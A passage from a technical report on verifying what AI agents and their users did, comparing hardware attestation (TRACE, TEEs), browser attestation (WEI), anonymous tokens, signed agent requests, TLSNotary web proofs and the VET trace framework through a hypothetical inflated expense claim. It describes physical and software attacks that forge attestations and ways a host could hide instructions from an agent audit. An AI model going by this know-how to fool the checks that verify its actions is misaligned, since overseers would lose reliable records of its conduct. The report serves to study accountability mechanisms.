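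Attestation supports some fields better than others. Somebody has to label the data "confidential", and the hardware can't check whether that label is right. The sample also includes a hash of Claude Sonnet 4.6's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights, so a company that uses the model over the internet would have to get the hash from Anthropic.

In OPAQUE (2026), the company's own announcement, its chief executive claims that people can use TRACE to prove what AI agents "actually did". This is true only of actions that the attested software carried out or observed. Suppose the provider ran Mara's agent on attested servers and kept TRACE records. If the model had received "84.20" and then called the submission tool with 842, the transcript would show the mistake, and the provider couldn't alter the transcript afterwards without changing its hash.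 This would be a real improvement on the provider's ordinary logs. But if Mara had typed in a false tool result, the attested server would have recorded the false amount as it received it.

Both announcements report about 135,000 downloads of the library in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this number is a poor measure of how many companies use TRACE. The format is also new, and the June version came with a warning that later versions might not be compatible with it. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed from their statements all mention of the Coalition for Secure AI, which was supposed to host the technical work.

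### Which laptops and phones have a suitable TEE

Mara's laptop has none of the hardware that the first version of TRACE supports. That version works with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines on server processors, and with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip for running AI models.

Intel used to offer a TEE on personal computers called Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let an ordinary application run part of its code in isolation. Intel kept SGX on its server chips, but the 9th and 10th generations of Core were its last personal computer chips to support SGX applications, according to TechSpot's *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security*. Someone with an old enough laptop may still be able to run f in SGX, but a developer can't rely on that for a public product.

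Many laptops do have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Otsuka and colleagues explain that this component records how the machine started and how it is configured. A TPM could help show that Mara's laptop had started an unmodified operating system, but it doesn't give the expense tool a protected place to run, so other software on the laptop could still interfere.

Apple's Secure Enclave protects keys and fingerprint data, but the rest of a developer's program has to run elsewhere. Darkbloom, a project that runs AI models on other people's Macs, keeps its keys in the Secure Enclave and relies on macOS to isolate its software. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts this isolation in the same class as a hardened Linux container, which separates programs that share one operating system. It may be enough to stop a curious owner, but it is weaker than the TEEs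 in servers, which encrypt the program's memory in hardware.

Android phones have TEEs, but phone makers decide what runs in them. Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE* says that a single party develops all the applications for Trusty, Google's TEE system, and that outside developers' applications aren't supported. Newer phones may also offer protected virtual machines, which, according to Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*, keep their code intact and their data confidential even if an attacker has taken over Android itself. Android Authority reported that Android 16 would require these machines to support remote attestation, which makes them the closest match to what f needs.

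But ordinary apps couldn't use them. According to the Android Open Source Project documentation, the necessary permission is limited to privileged apps in Android 14 and to preinstalled apps in Android 15, except through a command that developers can use for testing. If Google keeps this rule, a phone maker could offer attested tools in its own assistant, but an independent company couldn't.

Wider access would also create a privacy problem. According to the Ritual developer's essay, every attestation in Intel's standard format contains an identifier for the processor. If laptops worked the same way, Mara's employer and a shop could compare attestations and discover that they had dealt with the same computer, even if she had used different names. An intermediary could check each attestation and remove the identifier, but the employer would then have to trust the intermediary.

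### When attested code receives a false input

Even if Mara's laptop had a suitable TEE, the program f might take the bank page from her ordinary browser, where an extension could change 84.20 to 842 before f received it. The hardware would then sign the correct measurement of f along with the wrong amount, and all of the employer's checks would succeed.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish two kinds of integrity. Computational integrity means that the output came from running the program on the input. Data integrity, in their sense, means that the program fetched its data from a particular source. In this example, the employer has only computational integrity.

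The program could instead open its own encrypted connection to the bank. The extension then couldn't change the page, and the employer would have good evidence that the amount came from the bank's server. Some systems for producing web proofs use a TEE in this way. Mara would have to give f her bank login, or at least a session it could use, and trust f not to misuse it. She could read f's source code, or ask someone who understands it to do so, and use the measurement to confirm that the same code is running.

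Even then, proving where data came from doesn't prove that it is correct, as Allen and colleagues point out. In their example, a program that fetches a weather report can prove which website the report came from, but not that it rained. Mara's employer would probably accept the bank's figure anyway, because a bank has little reason to help her inflate a claim.

A direct connection doesn't help with the receipt in step B, which comes from a file on Mara's laptop. A program in the TEE could prove that it sent exactly that file to the portal, but not that the file was genuine.

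Approval is also difficult because a TEE usually has no screen or keyboard of its own. If f needs Mara's approval for 84.20 euros, the request and her answer both pass through the laptop's operating system, where malware could show her one amount and approve another. Approving on her phone would help, with or without a TEE.

### When the owner can open the machine

Cloud customers use TEEs to protect their data from the company that runs the servers. On Mara's laptop the employer would rely on the TEE to protect the program from Mara, who can open the case whenever she likes. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), an article from a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. In 2025 researchers showed how little such attacks can cost:

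| Attack | Equipment | Hardware attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | less than 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | sensitive data from protected servers |
| WireTap | under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | a signing key for forged attestations, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory | signing keys, in about 15 minutes for TDX |

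Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven reports that Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for an earlier attack by the Leuven team, but that Battering RAM exploited a weakness in the hardware.

WireTap and TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere, matter more to Mara's employer because they extracted signing keys. Someone with such a key can sign a document containing any measurement, whether or not the measured program ever ran. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps data confidential, and received a secret the network shares with its trusted machines. The TEE.fail team forged a TDX document with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification software accepted it at the highest level of trust. According to SecurityWeek,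 the stolen keys also let an attacker run AI workloads without protection while appearing to use Nvidia's confidential computing. TEE.fail therefore affects every hardware platform named in the first version of TRACE, apart from OPAQUE's own.

Intel and AMD don't plan to fix this. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on SEV-SNP. That position is defensible for processors in a data centre with guards and cameras, where an attacker would have trouble getting near the machine unnoticed, but it doesn't help a verifier whose evidence comes from a computer in somebody's home.

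The researchers attacked servers, so their results don't establish how well a future laptop would resist, but the costs are still a useful guide. Claiming 842 euros instead of 84.20 would gain Mara about 758 euros, which might not cover a thousand dollars of equipment. But she could use a stolen key for repeated claims, or sell forged attestations, until somebody noticed and the maker revoked the key. An employer might reasonably accept this risk for hotel bills, but a bank approving large transfers probably shouldn't.

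A TEE on the laptop would still make things harder for malware, which can't attach equipment to the machine. But some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the company's first with SEV-SNP. These keys are supposed to prove that a processor runs up-to-date firmware, but an attacker who obtains the root secret by exploiting old firmware could sign attestations that report a newer, safer version. A verifier therefore has to consider which generation of processor signed an attestation, and may have to reject older processors even when they appear fully updated.

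Most proposed remedies for physical attacks involve verifying where a machine is and who controls it. The Ritual developer's essay points out that an attestation from one of Google's TDX machines looks the same as one from a machine in a basement, because Google doesn't sign it. Intel has designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls the machine with a particular processor, but the tools for it weren't available when the essay appeared. Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, sends people to confirm that a provider has the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also proposes defending against physical attacks by having organisations endorse TEEs. AWS already signs its Nitro attestations, so a Proof-of-Guardrail attestation at least shows that AWS ran the machine. The developer warns, though, that Nitro doesn't encrypt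 memory and so wouldn't stop an AWS insider with physical access.

None of this helps with a laptop in Mara's kitchen, because only Mara can say what has happened to it there. Her employer could run f on a computer in its own office, where she couldn't tamper with it. But her bank page would then be in f's memory, and the employer would have the physical access an attacker needs to read it.

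## Attesting the user's browser: Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal

A TEE on Mara's laptop would let her employer check one small program. The employer might settle for a broader, vaguer assurance that the claim came from a normal browser on a laptop that nobody had tampered with. In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which would have let any website request such an assurance. Google dropped the proposal that November after strong objections. Phone apps already had similar checks, and web companies have since turned to anonymous tokens for visitors and signatures for agents.

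### From the page to the attester and back

The attester examines the device and signs the result. In *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023) expected the attester would usually be the operating system's maker. A check on Mara's portal would have gone as follows.

1. The portal's page writes down details of the request it is about to make, such as the address and a request number. This text is the content binding.
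2. The browser adds the site's domain, hashes the result and passes the hash to the attester.
3. The attester signs a token that contains the hash and its verdict on the device.
4. The page sends the token to the portal's server along with the request.
5. The server checks the signature with the attester's public key, compares the hash with the request, and decides whether to trust the verdict.

The server could also query the attester about whether the device was unusually active. The content binding would have stopped a thief from attaching Mara's token to a different request. The check had to run on the server because Mara could alter any check that ran in the page.

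The token would have taken up about 500 bytes. Google had settled only part of its contents:

| Information | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|
| The attester's name, such as "Google Play" | Included |
| Whether the attester considers the device trustworthy | Included |
| The hash of the content binding | Included |
| A more detailed verdict on the device | Undecided |
| The name of the browser, such as Firefox or Safari | Undecided |
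| A signal for limiting requests from one device | Undecided |
| A unique device identifier | Ruled out |

### Google's reasons and safeguards

Wiser and colleagues gave several examples of sites that need to trust a visitor's software. Advertisers pay for people, not bots, to see their ads. Social networks want to know whether real people liked a post, and players of online games want to know that their opponents aren't cheating. A bank could use the token to notice that a request came from a fake banking app. Many sites already try to detect such problems by fingerprinting, which means collecting enough details about a browser to recognise it again. Google hoped that the token's short signed verdict would replace fingerprinting, although a site could have used both.

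The proposal included some protections for users. Attesters would report only a coarse level of trust, such as low, medium or high, and would have to serve every browser on their platform on the same terms. Browsers would keep tokens for different sites separate, so two sites couldn't match them. Users could keep using their extensions.

The most unusual safeguard was the holdback, in which the platform would behave as if it didn't support WEI for a small percentage of browser-site pairs. If the rate was 5 per cent and the portal had 2,000 users, refusing everyone without a token would lock out about 100 employees with good laptops. The portal would therefore have to offer another way in, which people with unusual browsers could also use.

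But the rate is hard to choose. At 0.1 per cent, the portal would lock out only two employees, and the employer might just tell them to phone the help desk. At a high rate, the token would be much less useful against fraud. Wiser and colleagues also acknowledged that some important uses needed a verdict every time. Google conceded in September 2023 that the holdback didn't go far enough, according to minutes from W3C (2023). Neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain it, and users could override it.

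### The objections

The engineers expected more debate about how attesters would issue tokens than about the web interface, according to Chromium's *Intent to Prototype*, the notice announcing the experiment. Many critics objected to giving sites such tokens at all.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal because web standards try not to assume particular hardware or software. In a statement that trashhalo reposted on a forum in *Mozilla Standards Positions Opposes Web Integrity API*, Mozilla said that avoiding these assumptions ensures that no single party decides which devices and browsers may use the web. EFF predicted that some sites would block everyone without an approved operating system and browser, and that new browsers would find it harder to get started. Educated Guesswork concluded in *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* that the proposal would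 ultimately lead to a closed web.

Google's engineers had recognised this risk. They suggested, among other remedies, that attesters recommend browsers to sites, so that a new browser's developers would have to convince only a few attesters. That would save the developers a lot of work, but it would also let those few companies keep the browser off much of the web. Mozilla (2026) later described users as losing control both to the attester that approves devices and to the site that decides which software to accept.

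The protection against tracking was also unfinished. Google wanted attesters to be able to inspect a limited number of tokens to find mistakes, but was still researching how to do this without letting attesters track users across the web. Until it found a way, users would have had to trust the attester not to track them.

EFF's broader complaint was that WEI would reduce people's control over their own computers. Today, if a site refuses Firefox, Mara can have her browser describe itself as Chrome. With WEI, the attester could report on her device and she couldn't change the report. Doctorow (2026) makes a similar argument in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is as terrible as old scheme*, starting from the old technical name for a browser, "user agent". He thinks a browser should work for its user, for example by blocking trackers if the user wants.

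No redesign can fully resolve this complaint, because attestation is useful as evidence only if the device's owner can't change it. The complaint matters less when the employer owns the laptop. A company that checks its own machines doesn't reduce Mara's control over hers, as long as she can still file claims some other way.

### Attestation on phones

On 2 November 2023 Google said the proposal was "no longer being considered by the Chrome team", as 9to5Google reported. Google (2023) announced a narrower experiment for WebViews, the components that display web pages inside Android apps. The experiment would let a company whose media plays in another developer's app check that the app is trustworthy.

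Google modelled WEI on two checks that phone apps already used, Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity. These help a developer's server check that a request comes from the genuine app on an acceptable device. If Mara's employer had an expense app, it could use them to reject claims sent from a modified copy. The employer still couldn't tell whether Mara or an agent controlling her screen had tapped "Submit".

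Phones also show that the worry about exclusion was realistic. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security and privacy, fails Play Integrity's checks, according to CyberInsider. Someone with a well-protected phone may therefore be unable to use an app that requires Google's approval.

In April 2026 Google introduced a phone check for ordinary websites. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a challenge in which visitors scan a QR code to prove that a human is present. According to Google's support page, the challenge requires an iPhone or iPad with a recent enough operating system, or an Android device with a recent version of Google Play Services. Android Authority reported that this requirement would make browsing much harder for people who have removed Google's software from their phones. GrapheneOS' developers and Doctorow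 compared the check to WEI.

The comparison is slightly overstated as long as visitors have another option. According to the support page, the check is an experimental preview and people can choose a visual or audio challenge instead. But Mozilla reports that bots now solve such puzzles faster and more reliably than people do. Sites may therefore want to drop the puzzles, which could lock out visitors without an approved phone.

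### How blind signing works

Privacy Pass is a family of protocols that let visitors to a site prove, without revealing who they are, that a trusted party has checked them. Its developers began in 2018 by trying to help users of Tor, a network that hides people's locations, who kept having to solve puzzles on sites protected by Cloudflare. Someone who solved one puzzle received several tokens to use on later visits. Since 2022, Apple has used Privacy Pass for its Private Access Tokens, which show that a site's visitor has an approved Apple device. HTTP Toolkit explains that the site learns only that a trusted provider has verified the client.

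The issuer signs each token without seeing it. In one version of Privacy Pass, it uses RSA, a common signature method based on remainders. Real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, but in a small example, the issuer could publish the numbers 33 and 3 and keep the number 7 secret. Raising a number to the 3rd power, then raising the result to the 7th, and keeping only the remainder after division by 33 gives back the original number.

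Mara's browser invents a token whose hash, h, is 5. It also picks a random number, r, which is 2 here.

```
browser sends:       b = h × r^3 = 5 × 8   = 7    (mod 33)
issuer returns:      b^7                   = 28   (mod 33)
browser divides by r:  s = 28 / 2          = 14
site checks:         s^3 = 14^3            = 5    (mod 33)
```

The last line gives the token's hash, so the site knows that the issuer's secret key produced the signature 14. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. Suppose the site later gives it a list of spent tokens that includes Mara's and one with the hash 13. Another browser could have sent the same 7 by combining the hash 13 with the random number 4, because 13 × 64 also leaves a remainder of 7. So the issuer can't tell which of the two tokens it signed for Mara, even if it works with the site and has unlimited computing power.

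This hides which token is Mara's, but only if the issuer also signs tokens for many other people. If it signed only one token that day, it would know whose it was. It could also cheat by using a different key for each person, which would link each token to its owner. Large services sign enough tokens to prevent the first problem. Cloudflare's system scales to billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post. The issuer's name can still reveal something about Mara, for example that she subscribes to a particular VPN, a service that hides her network address.

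Wiser and colleagues considered using Privacy Pass for WEI but rejected it. An issuer that can't trace its tokens can't find out which ones it gave to bots by mistake, so it has trouble improving its checks.

### Anonymous tokens for agents

Mozilla, Cloudflare, Chrome's developers and others began sketching a broader system, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), at a W3C workshop in May 2026. Mozilla starts from the premise that a site can stop mass abuse by limiting how much each visitor can do, based on something an attacker can't easily copy, without knowing who the visitor is or which browser they use.

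For example, Mara's VPN company could give her browser a few endorsements because she pays for a subscription. When she visits a shop, her browser exchanges one for a credential with a hidden balance. The browser uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the endorsement came from a company on the shop's list. The proof reveals nothing else, so the shop doesn't learn which company it was. The shop can then raise the balance if she behaves well or lower it if she doesn't, without seeing the balance or recognising her on her next visit.

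Mozilla also has an answer to Google's concern about mistakes. Browsers would submit encrypted information about who had vouched for them, and several computers would jointly calculate how much abuse came through each company. The shop would get the totals but no individual's data.

An agent could carry Mara's credential, and she would lose access if it misbehaved, or the agent's operator could vouch for it. PACT is still a sketch, and Mozilla says the whole system needs a rigorous security analysis. PACT's advantage over WEI is that anyone could apply to vouch for users, not only device makers. But each site would still choose whom to trust, so cautious sites might accept only a few large companies.

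Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a similar scheme for automated clients. An attester checks, for instance, that an agent's operator is a registered company. The agent then proves to a site in zero knowledge that it has passed, and receives a credential for a fixed number of requests. To prevent the agent from collecting several credentials, the proof includes a value that stays the same for that agent on that site during a set period. The site can enforce its limit but can't tell which approved agent sent a request. Rescorla and Barnes say their system doesn't support auditing a bot's behaviour, since an auditor would need to know which bot did what.

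### Agents that sign their requests

Web Bot Auth takes the opposite approach and has agents identify themselves openly, as Amazon wanted Perplexity to do. The IETF set up a working group for it in October 2025, and the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter* covers agents that act for users. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the group planned to finish its authentication standard by April 2026, but it was still working on a draft in September.

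*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way for agents to sign their requests to websites. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs each request with the matching secret key. The request includes the address so that the site can fetch the public key and check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the operator's secret key signed the request, but not that the agent is harmless or that a user authorised the request.

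The agent also chooses how much of the request to sign. The draft requires only the site's name or full address, and the signature's own details. If an agent signed only the portal's name, the signature would be valid for a claim of any amount until it expired. In August 2025, Willison, a software developer, found a more specific signature on a request from ChatGPT's agent. It was valid for an hour and covered the site, the type of request and the page's path, but not the body, which usually holds the contents of a web form.

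For an expense claim, the agent should therefore add a hash of the body and sign that too:

```
POST /claims
Content-Digest: (hash of the claim for 842 euros)
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=...;expires=...;keyid=...;
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
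Signature: (signature made with the operator's key)
```

The draft makes this hash optional because most automated requests only fetch a page and because an agent would have to hold the whole body in memory before sending it.

Such signatures suit agents that run on a company's own servers. The browser that ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud already signs its requests, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Giving a key to an agent on Mara's laptop is harder. If every copy of the agent contained the same secret key, one user could extract it and sign anything in the operator's name. If each user had a separate key, sites could track users by their keys, which is why Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals. The operator could keep the key on its server and sign each request there, but it would then have to receive details of what Mara was sending.

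### The claim for 842 euros

If the portal had used WEI when Mara's inflated claim arrived in step C, the page could have included the amount in the content binding. The token would then show that an acceptable device was about to submit a claim for 842 euros, but not whether Mara, an agent or an extension had entered that amount. Even a modified browser could have requested a token, because WEI assessed the device and its software without restricting what the browser did.

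The employer would learn even less about the claim from a Privacy Pass token. The issuer may have signed it days earlier, without seeing the token and before anyone had entered an amount, so the same token would also work for a claim of 84.20. Mara has to sign in to file a claim, so her employer would know whose account it is even if the portal used tokens. The portal could use them to keep bots from flooding its login page, but not to resolve a dispute over an expense.

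A signature from an agent in the cloud would be better evidence if it covered the request's body. The employer could then show that a request for 842 euros came from the provider's system, and Mara couldn't have forged it on her laptop. The employer would need to save the public key with the claim, since operators remove old keys from their websites. But if the provider lets Mara type in the cloud browser, as Meta does with Muse, the employer would still need the provider's records to find out whether she or the model entered the amount.

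If the claim had no signature, the employer would learn nothing from that. Meunier and Major warn that an unsigned request isn't evidence that either a human or a bot sent it.

Google's QR code would at least involve a second device, but scanning it proves only that someone with a suitable phone was there. Unlike approving the claim on Mara's phone, it doesn't show that anyone saw the amount.

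## Proving one web exchange: notarised connections in VET

Mara's employer can learn little about the hotel charge in step A from a check on her browser, so it needs evidence of what the bank's server sent. A web proof is evidence that a named web server sent or received certain data over an encrypted connection. It is made with the help of a notary, a computer that takes part in the connection but cannot read it. TLSNotary, a protocol for making web proofs, began with a post on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013 (TLSNotary, 2025), and a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation now develops it. In December 2025, researchers at Oxford used it in VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a framework for proving what an AI agent did.

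### Why an encrypted session proves nothing to others

When Mara opens her bank's website, her browser and the bank's server agree on secret session keys. They use these keys to encrypt each message and compute its tag, a checksum that nobody can produce without the keys. A correct tag lets the browser verify that a page came from the bank, because only the browser and the server have the keys and the browser didn't create the page itself.

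Her employer can't draw the same conclusion. Mara's laptop has the key too, so she can change the page and compute a new tag. Here k is the shared key and MAC is the function that produces the tag:

```
bank sends:    "Hotel, 84.20 EUR"     MAC(k, "Hotel, 84.20 EUR")
Mara writes:   "Hotel, 842.00 EUR"    MAC(k, "Hotel, 842.00 EUR")
```

Both tags are valid. A digital signature from the bank would prevent this, but according to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, TLS gives a server no way to sign the data it sends. A recording of a session that Mara ran alone is therefore no more convincing than a screenshot, according to TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026). Adding a zero-knowledge proof afterwards wouldn't help, because she could make one about the forged page just as easily. Somebody else has to take part during the session.

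### Sharing the key with a notary

TLSNotary splits the key between Mara's laptop and the notary. They use their shares in multi-party computation (MPC), which lets computers calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other.

The split happens at the step where the laptop and the bank would normally agree on a shared secret. TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase* describes a three-party version of this exchange. Real connections use elliptic curves and very large numbers, but this example uses ordinary powers and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The base, 5, is public. The laptop picks 3 as its secret number, the notary picks 4 and the bank picks 6.

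```
public numbers:         laptop 5^3 = 10   notary 5^4 = 4   bank 5^6 = 8

laptop sends the bank:  10 × 4 = 17     (mod 23)
bank computes:          17^6   = 12     (mod 23)
laptop computes:        8^3    = 6      (mod 23)
notary computes:        8^4    = 2      (mod 23)
check:                  6 × 2  = 12     (mod 23)
```

The bank now has the secret, 12, while the laptop has only 6 and the notary has only 2. The bank received one number, 17, as it would from any visitor, so it needs no new software. The session then continues as follows.

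1. The laptop and the notary use MPC to turn their shares into shares of the session keys, and encrypt Mara's request together.
2. The laptop sends the request to the bank, which returns the encrypted page.
3. The laptop gives the notary commitments to the request and the page. A commitment works like a hash of the data mixed with a random number, so it fixes the data without revealing them. The notary is still withholding its share of the key, so Mara can't produce a valid tag for a different page.
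4. The notary signs the commitments, including one to the server's identity.
5. Mara, who alone can read the page, stores the signed commitments and later reveals the parts she chooses.

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, the notary can see only the time of the session, the length of the messages, the number of times they went back and forth and the encryption method. It doesn't learn what the page says or which bank Mara uses.

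### The hotel charge without the balance

For step A, the bank's server might return this:

```
{"account":"1234567", "balance":"2310.55",
 "payments":[
   {"payee":"Hotel","amount":"84.20","currency":"EUR"},
   {"payee":"Pharmacy","amount":"17.90","currency":"EUR"}]}
```

Mara could show her employer only this part:

```
server:  bank.example
data:    [hidden] {"payee":"Hotel","amount":"84.20","currency":"EUR"} [hidden]
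```

The employer checks the notary's signature, then uses the bank's certificate to confirm that the key in the session belonged to bank.example. Finally, it checks that the revealed text matches the signed commitments. If Mara had changed 84.20 to 842.00, the last check would fail. Her balance, her visit to the pharmacy and the cookie in her request stay hidden.

She could also hide the amount and prove only that it was below a travel limit of 100 euros. TLSNotary can produce a hash of the hidden amount and prove that the hash matches the session. A separate zero-knowledge program can then prove statements about the hashed number.

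Hiding parts of a page can also mislead the reader. Mara could reveal the charge but hide the line showing that the hotel refunded it, or she could transfer money to a friend with the message "Hotel, 842 EUR" and reveal only the message. The employer should therefore decide in advance which fields it needs, such as the payee, date and status of the payment, and reject any proof that hides one of them.

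### Who has to trust the notary

A dishonest notary could help Mara invent a whole session, and the notary's signature would still be valid. So a web proof convinces only people who trust the notary. If Mara ran the notary on her own laptop, she would have both shares of the key and could forge any session.

Mara's employer can act as the notary itself instead of relying on a stranger. Its expense portal would connect to her laptop while the tool reads the bank page, and Mara would still choose what to reveal. This suits an expense claim well, because the employer is the one that needs convincing and its server is always online. But the provider, or a court, would have to trust the employer's account of the session.

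An independent notary's signature is useful to more people, including Mara. If she notarised her connection to the portal in step C, she could later prove that she submitted 84.20 and that the portal accepted it, even if her employer's log now showed 842. To guard against a corrupt notary, a verifier can require separate proofs from several notaries and accept the result only if enough of them agree.

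TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) presents a faster method without MPC. The notary forwards and records the encrypted traffic between the laptop and the bank. The laptop has the whole key this time, but it can't replace a page that the notary has already recorded. Afterwards, the laptop proves in zero knowledge that its key belongs to the recorded session and that the bank's tags are correct.

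With this method, the notary learns which bank Mara uses, and the bank sees a login from the notary's network address, which it may block. Somebody who redirected the notary's traffic to a fake server could also trick the notary into accepting a false page. For a bank account, the slower method seems better.

### An identity document and a trace

A notarised page doesn't show what an agent did with it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs from the model and the tools into a record of the agent's work. This is meant to protect against a dishonest host, the person or company whose computer runs the agent's software. Such a host could use a different model, alter the inputs or write an answer and attribute it to the agent. Grigor and colleagues mostly have hosting companies in mind, though they also mention developers who impersonated their own agents for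 money. When an agent runs on Mara's laptop, she is the host, and her employer has reason to doubt her.

An Agent Identity Document (AID) lists the agent's model and tools, along with the method for verifying each. For Mara's agent, a shortened one might look like this:

```json
{
  "agent_name": "ExpenseAgent",
  "core": {
    "model": "claude-haiku-4.5",
    "endpoint": "api.provider.example",
    "injection_algorithm_uid": "sha256:51c0...",
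    "parsing_algorithm_uid": "sha256:9d7e...",
    "verification": {
      "TLSNotary": { "notary_public_key": "..." } }
  },
  "tools": [
    { "name": "read_bank_charge",
      "endpoint": "bank.example",
      "injection_algorithm_uid": "sha256:70b2...",
      "parsing_algorithm_uid": "sha256:c4aa...",
      "verification": {
        "TLSNotary": { "notary_public_key": "..." } } }
  ]
}
```

The injection algorithm turns the agent's input into a web request, and the parsing algorithm extracts the answer from the response. The document contains hashes of both algorithms, so a host can't use different ones without the verifier noticing. The agent's ID is a hash of the whole document, so an agent that switches to another model or notary gets a new ID.

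The execution trace is the list of steps that the agent took. Each step contains the model's text, y, and a set of tool calls, T. Each call consists of the tool's name, its input and its result:

```
step 0:  y = "I'll look up the hotel charge."
         T = {(read_bank_charge, "hotel", "84.20 EUR")}
step 1:  y = "I'll attach the receipt."
         T = {(read_file, "receipt.pdf", "r-17")}
step 2:  y = "I'll submit the claim."
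         T = {(submit_claim, "84.20 EUR, r-17", "accepted")}
```

For each exchange with a web server, the verifier checks the notary's signature and the server's name. It uses the algorithms in the AID to confirm that the request and response match the trace. It also checks that the steps fit together, for example that the result of step 0 appears in what the model received before step 1. Grigor and colleagues prove that nobody can feasibly forge a trace if nobody can forge the proof for any of its components. The guarantee holds only against attackers that every component's proof can resist, so one weak proof weakens the guarantee for the whole trace. In this example, `read_file` can't have a web proof because no web server took part.

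VET would still help with the inflated claim. If the model received 84.20 and asked the tool to submit 842, a web proof of the model's response would show that the model made the mistake. The employer wouldn't need the provider's records or have to trust Mara's log. If the model had asked for 84.20 and Mara had changed the amount herself, she couldn't produce such a proof for 842.

However, VET allows the host to hide secrets such as the agent's instructions. Mara could instruct the model to add 757.80 euros, hide that instruction, and present the model's genuine request for 842 euros. The employer would have to see everything the model had received about the claim before blaming the model.

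### What notarising each message costs

Grigor and colleagues measured how long notarised calls to several companies' models took. They ran the agent's software and a notary on Google Cloud machines with very fast connections and a round trip of about 5 milliseconds between them. The agent sent 500 bytes and received about a kilobyte each time, in conversations of up to 32 messages. The table gives average times in milliseconds and, for the last message, the multiple of the direct call:

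| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,180 | 2,290 | 3,300 | 7,300 (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 | 1,970 | 2,460 | 6,610 (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,590 | 4,680 | 5,340 | 8,860 (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 753 | 756 | 1,330 | 5,940 (7.89×) |
| Mistral 8B | 901 | 1,060 | 1,590 | 6,030 (6.70×) |

The abstract describes the overhead as "typically under 3×", but by the 32nd message only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was below that. The claim fits the average over a session better, since a whole 32-message session took 136.1 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 direct calls to Claude Haiku 4.5.

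The multiples for the 32nd message may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared it with a single short call, and a model may need longer to read a long conversation even without a notary. However, the times for the first message seem to leave out the initial setup. Elsewhere the paper reports that a complete notarised call to Mistral 8B takes 2.93 seconds, over three times as long as the direct call.

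Notarising takes more work as a conversation grows, because the agent resends the whole conversation to the model with every message, and the laptop and notary have to prepare for every byte. Grigor and colleagues first tried one long connection, which took 9.8 seconds to set up and had room for only six messages. They then used a new connection for each message and prepared the next one in the background, which reduced the initial setup to about 1.5 seconds. Summarising the older parts of a conversation would also reduce the work.

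Mara's home connection would be much slower than Google's. The *Frequently Asked Questions* estimate that a version planned for 2025 would upload 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for every kilobyte sent to the website and 40 kilobytes for every kilobyte received. Reading a 100-kilobyte bank page with a one-kilobyte request would therefore require uploading about 39 megabytes, which would take about 16 seconds at 20 megabits per second.

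Mara could put up with that for one bank page, but notarising the model as well would be harder. By the 32nd message in a conversation like the one Grigor and colleagues tested, the request would be about 47 kilobytes long. On the same estimates, her laptop would have to upload nearly 500 megabytes for that message alone, which would take over three minutes.

### TEE proxies and zero-knowledge proofs

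VET lets the agent's developer choose a different kind of proof for each component. Grigor and colleagues estimate the costs as follows:

| Method | Best suited to | Whom the verifier trusts | Time compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE proxy | web services, if the data aren't secret | hardware maker, enclave, web service | about 1× |
| Program in a TEE | models and tools on the host's own machine | hardware maker, enclave | 1–1.3× |
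| Web proof | web services, including secret data | notary, web service | 2–5× |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the computation | very small models and tools | the cryptography | 100–10,000× |

A TEE proxy is a program in a trusted execution environment that forwards requests to a website and signs the responses. In the tests, it added between 0 and 18 per cent overhead compared with direct calls. But it has to read everything it forwards, so Mara would have to give it her bank login cookie and rely on hardware that researchers have already broken.

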